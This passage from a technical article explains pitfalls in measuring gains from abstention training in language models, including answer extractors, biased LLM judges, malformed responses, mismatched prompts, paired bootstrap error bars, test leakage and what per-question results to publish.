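The human graders found that the examples helped a little. Exact matching exaggerated the improvement about fivefold, probably because the examples showed the model how short its answers should be. Training on short reference answers could exaggerate a gain in the same way. InstructGPT, used as a grader, ranked the two versions in the wrong order, partly because it accepted long answers that contained unsupported details.

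*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems and found that matching and human grading ranked them differently on NQ but identically on TriviaQA. An evaluator can check whether exact matching changes the ranking by having people grade a sample of the answers it rejected from each system.

### Learning where to put the answer

Before grading, a program called an extractor usually has to find the final answer in the response. If training teaches the model to put its answer where the extractor looks, measured accuracy rises even when the answers stay the same.

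Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 500 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, one untuned model tended to state its answer in a sentence, while the trained version more often put it in a LaTeX box, which marks the final answer. The measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that recognized only boxed answers. On the same responses, it was 9.8 points with an extractor that recognized either form, and 1.0 point with one that also recognized options written out in full.

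When Lyu used the extractor that read both forms, 82% of the reported gain disappeared across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by a different method, only 2% disappeared. These results don't measure the extractor's effect in abstention training, but they show that the choice of extractor can account for most of a reported gain.

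An evaluator can correct for this without collecting new responses by grading the stored ones twice, once requiring the expected format and once accepting any clear answer. In an example from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 13 points under strict grading and by 3 under lenient grading. The evaluator should also report how often the extractor finds an answer in each model's responses. Lyu's own extractor found one in 87% of the untuned models' responses and 88% of the trained models', so extraction failures did not favour either group.

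### Judges that make different errors on different models

A language model that grades answers, usually called a judge, can recognize different wordings but makes mistakes of its own. Let θ be a system's true precision, u the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and v the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

measured precision = θu + (1 − θ)(1 − v)

If u and v are the same for two systems, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by u + v − 1, which lies between 0 and 1 for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. Shared error rates therefore make a lead look smaller but cannot reverse it.

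A judge can reverse the ranking of two systems if its error rate differs between them. In the running example, the trained model's true accuracy is 70% and the filter's is 65%. Suppose the judge rejects all wrong answers. If it accepts 90% of right answers from both systems, they score 63% and 58.5%, and the trained model's lead shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. If it accepts 85% of the trained model's right answers and 95% of the filter's, they score 59.5% and 61.8%, and the filter wrongly appears more accurate.

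Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against human labels on 300 outputs from two of their models and two of their datasets, with 100 outputs from each stage of training. The judge agreed with the human labels on 91% of the outputs. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it had marked down a correct answer. The researchers also tested four other judges, including GPT 5.5.

| Errors per 100 outputs | Untuned | Accuracy-trained | TruthRL |
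|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, correct answers marked down | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, other outputs marked correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT 5.5, correct answers marked down | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT 5.5, other outputs marked correct | 3 | 2 | 3 |

gpt-oss-20b looks like the better judge for this comparison, although GPT 5.5 agreed with people slightly more often, on about 93% of the outputs. gpt-oss-20b understated the number of correct answers by 8 per 100 at every stage, so its errors cancel when we compare stages. GPT 5.5 overstated the number by 1 per 100 for the untuned model and understated it by 5 for the accuracy-trained model, which would hide 6 points of improvement.

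However, a sample of 100 outputs per stage is too small to be conclusive. The difference between two of these error rates has a standard error of about 4 points, which is nearly as large as TruthRL's average lead over the semantic-entropy filter.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one of them, u + v − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, close to chance, and 0.38 on Qwen's.

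If we know u and v, we can solve the equation for the true precision:

θ = (measured precision + v − 1) / (u + v − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate u and v from human-graded answers and include the uncertainty in those estimates in the confidence interval. In one example, with u at 90% and v at 70%, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human-graded answers, even with an unlimited test set.

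Correcting for a judge's errors can make the estimate worse if the evaluator measures those errors on one model and applies them to both. In Fiedler's biology example, this changed the estimates of Gemma's lead from about −12 points to −33.0 and −21.8, although Gemma was ahead. A different correction, which used separate human labels for each model, got the sign right but overstated the lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points. The human-graded sample should therefore include answers from every system in the comparison, and a judge that is close to chance on any of them needs replacing.

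Grading errors can also distort the choice of a confidence score. Santilli and colleagues prove that errors unrelated to the score only add noise to AUROC, whereas errors that vary with the score can change the ranking of methods. When they graded by word overlap, answer length alone looked competitive with proper confidence scores. It came last when they graded with language-model judges, which agreed best with people on 450 answers. They also warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source of the confidence score, because its mistakes in the two roles could coincide.

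### Malformed responses

Some responses break off early or otherwise contain no usable answer. Suppose that 60 of the filter's 210 wrong answers in the running example were of this kind. The evaluator could treat them in three ways:

| Treatment of the 60 responses | Filter's coverage | Filter's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong answers | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Count them as abstentions | 54.0% | 27.8% |
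| Remove those questions from the filter's test | 57.4% | 27.8% |

The trained model has a risk of 30% at 60% coverage, so it does better than the filter under the first rule and seems to do worse under the other two. But under those two rules, the systems no longer have equal coverage. If the evaluator counts the 60 as abstentions, the filter has to release 60 more answers to return to 60% coverage. If half of those were right, the two systems would have the same risk.

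Zhang, Wang and colleagues scored only the questions on which every method gave a valid answer. They wanted to avoid penalizing the untuned models for the format of their answers, and they also point out that a malformed answer has no meaningful confidence score. Giving it an artificial one could distort the ranking and the whole risk-coverage curve.

Their rule keeps the questions the same for every system, but the results then describe only the remaining questions, which may be easier than the full set. Lyu instead counts every unreadable response as wrong, because an extractor allowed to skip questions might raise its accuracy by skipping hard ones. It is safest to publish the number of unreadable responses for each system and calculate the result both ways. If the same system wins under both rules, the choice between them doesn't matter.

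Terven and colleagues counted empty or truncated responses as errors for the reinforcement-learning models, but the filters withheld such responses and were not penalized for them. A real filter could do this, but so could a simple format check on the trained model's output. This difference in scoring therefore gives the filters an advantage unrelated to their confidence scores.

Evaluators can also confuse malformed responses with abstentions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, count a question as "not attempted" if they can't extract an answer. By this count, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unattempted, while a version trained for reasoning left 63. Some of that drop could come from a change in formatting rather than a greater willingness to answer. On the questions that both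 attempted, each was about 17% accurate.

### Different prompts for the two models

When Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with filters, they invited only TruthRL to abstain. The results therefore combine the effect of the prompt with the effect of training. Other comparisons can separate the two:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Untuned and trained models, both invited to abstain | Effect of training on answers and abstentions together |
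| Untuned and trained models, both told to answer | Effect of training on the answers |
| Untuned model with each prompt | Effect of the prompt |
| Filtered untuned model told to answer, trained model invited to abstain | Difference between two complete systems |

The first two comparisons isolate training. The last is the one a developer needs when choosing what to deploy.

Terven and colleagues gave the untuned model and the reinforcement-learning models the same prompt, so the trained versions' lower coverage came from training. The answers for the filters came from a different prompt, which told the model to give its best answer and not to abstain. The model still abstained or gave an invalid answer on 216 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 151 of the 500 NQ-Open questions, so an evaluator can't assume that a model has followed an answer-only prompt.

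The two models should also get the same number of attempts at each question. Tu and colleagues found that studies of reinforcement learning often count a question as solved if any of several responses is right, but allow the untuned model far fewer responses. Matching the number of attempts made several well-known gains shrink or disappear.

### Sampling noise

If we treat the two sets of 600 answers in the running example as independent samples, the 5-point difference has a standard error of

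√(0.70 × 0.30 / 600 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 600) ≈ 2.7 points

The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the lead could be chance.

The samples aren't independent, because both systems were given the same 1,000 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. With coverage fixed at 600, that standard error depends on how often only one system gives a right answer. If only the trained model is right on 60 questions and only the filter on 30, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the lead is clear. If the counts are 150 and 120, the standard error is still about 2.7. Each system's total can be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the results for each question.

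A paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keep both systems' results for each one.
2. If the developer trained the model several times with different random seeds, draw the same number of training runs at random, again allowing repeats.
3. Reset the filter's threshold to match the trained model's coverage, and calculate the difference in risk.
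4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Terven and colleagues used a version of this with fixed thresholds. They planned five comparisons, so they used 99% intervals to keep the chance of any false positive among the five at about 5%.

Resampling the training runs matters because a bootstrap that resamples only the questions describes one trained model rather than the training method. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, comparing responses in groups of eight instead of four changed the TriviaQA score by −0.020, +0.015 and +0.029 across three seeds. Someone who had run only the third seed might have reported a gain. Three runs are still very few, since on average one bootstrap sample in nine will contain the same run three times.

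Related questions also add to the uncertainty. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the grouping. In such cases, the bootstrap should resample whole groups of related questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their responses usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging several responses to each question can therefore reduce the noise and make a real difference easier to detect. Miller advises against lowering the randomness setting just to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under test.

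### Leaks between tuning and testing

Choosing the confidence score or training run with the best test result makes a system look better than it is, as does tuning a threshold on the test set. Suppose an evaluator tries four equally good confidence scores, each releasing 600 answers, and reports the best. If their errors were independent, chance would make the reported score look about 2 points better than it is. The bias is smaller when the scores release mostly the same answers. Terven and colleagues avoided this selection bias by keeping every planned seed and using the final version of each model.

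If test questions also appear in the training data, the trained model may remember the answers. This looks like better answering, and it can also help a probe trained on the same data. Before fitting their probes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed any training question whose text matched a test question after simple normalization. That misses paraphrases, so a stricter check would be to remove near matches too and test whether the gain remains.

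A model's original training data can also contain test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 had been trained on widely used mathematics benchmarks. Other researchers had reported that even random or incorrect rewards improved models, but on a new set of problems without leaks, Wu and colleagues found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvements. Comparing a model with its own untuned version doesn't fully solve this problem, because tuning might make memorized answers easier to produce. A new test set and a second model family are better safeguards.

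A threshold calibrated on one set of questions may also not fit another, as Moon found with PopQA. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector scored worse than the calibrated filter at the 0.85 threshold. The filter released only one answer, which was wrong, while the selector answered 4.3% of the questions with a risk of 33.8%. To find the cause, the evaluator can reset the threshold to match coverage on the new questions. If the filter then does well, the cause was its threshold, but if it still does badly, the cause was its ranking.

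### The minimum to publish

The most useful thing a study can publish is a file with one row per question and the results for both models. The file needs these columns:

| Column | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Question identifier, reference answers and any group it belongs to | Find overlaps and calculate paired or grouped standard errors |
| Full response from each model, with the prompt and training run | Extract and grade the answers again |
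| Extracted answer and grade, with malformed responses marked separately | Count corrected, spoiled and withheld answers under either rule |
| Untuned model's confidence score | Redraw the curve and match any coverage |
| Trained model's answer when told not to abstain | Compare forced-answer accuracy and swap answers and choices |

Alongside the file, the study should give the generation settings, the data splits, how it chose each threshold, the number of training runs, and the judge's error rates on human-graded answers from each model. Terven and colleagues published their code, settings and aggregate results, but not the individual responses or audit labels, so others can't regrade the answers or repeat the bootstrap from the published files. Lyu published a digital fingerprint of every response file so that others can confirm they are regrading the original responses, and offers on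 request the files that were too large to post.
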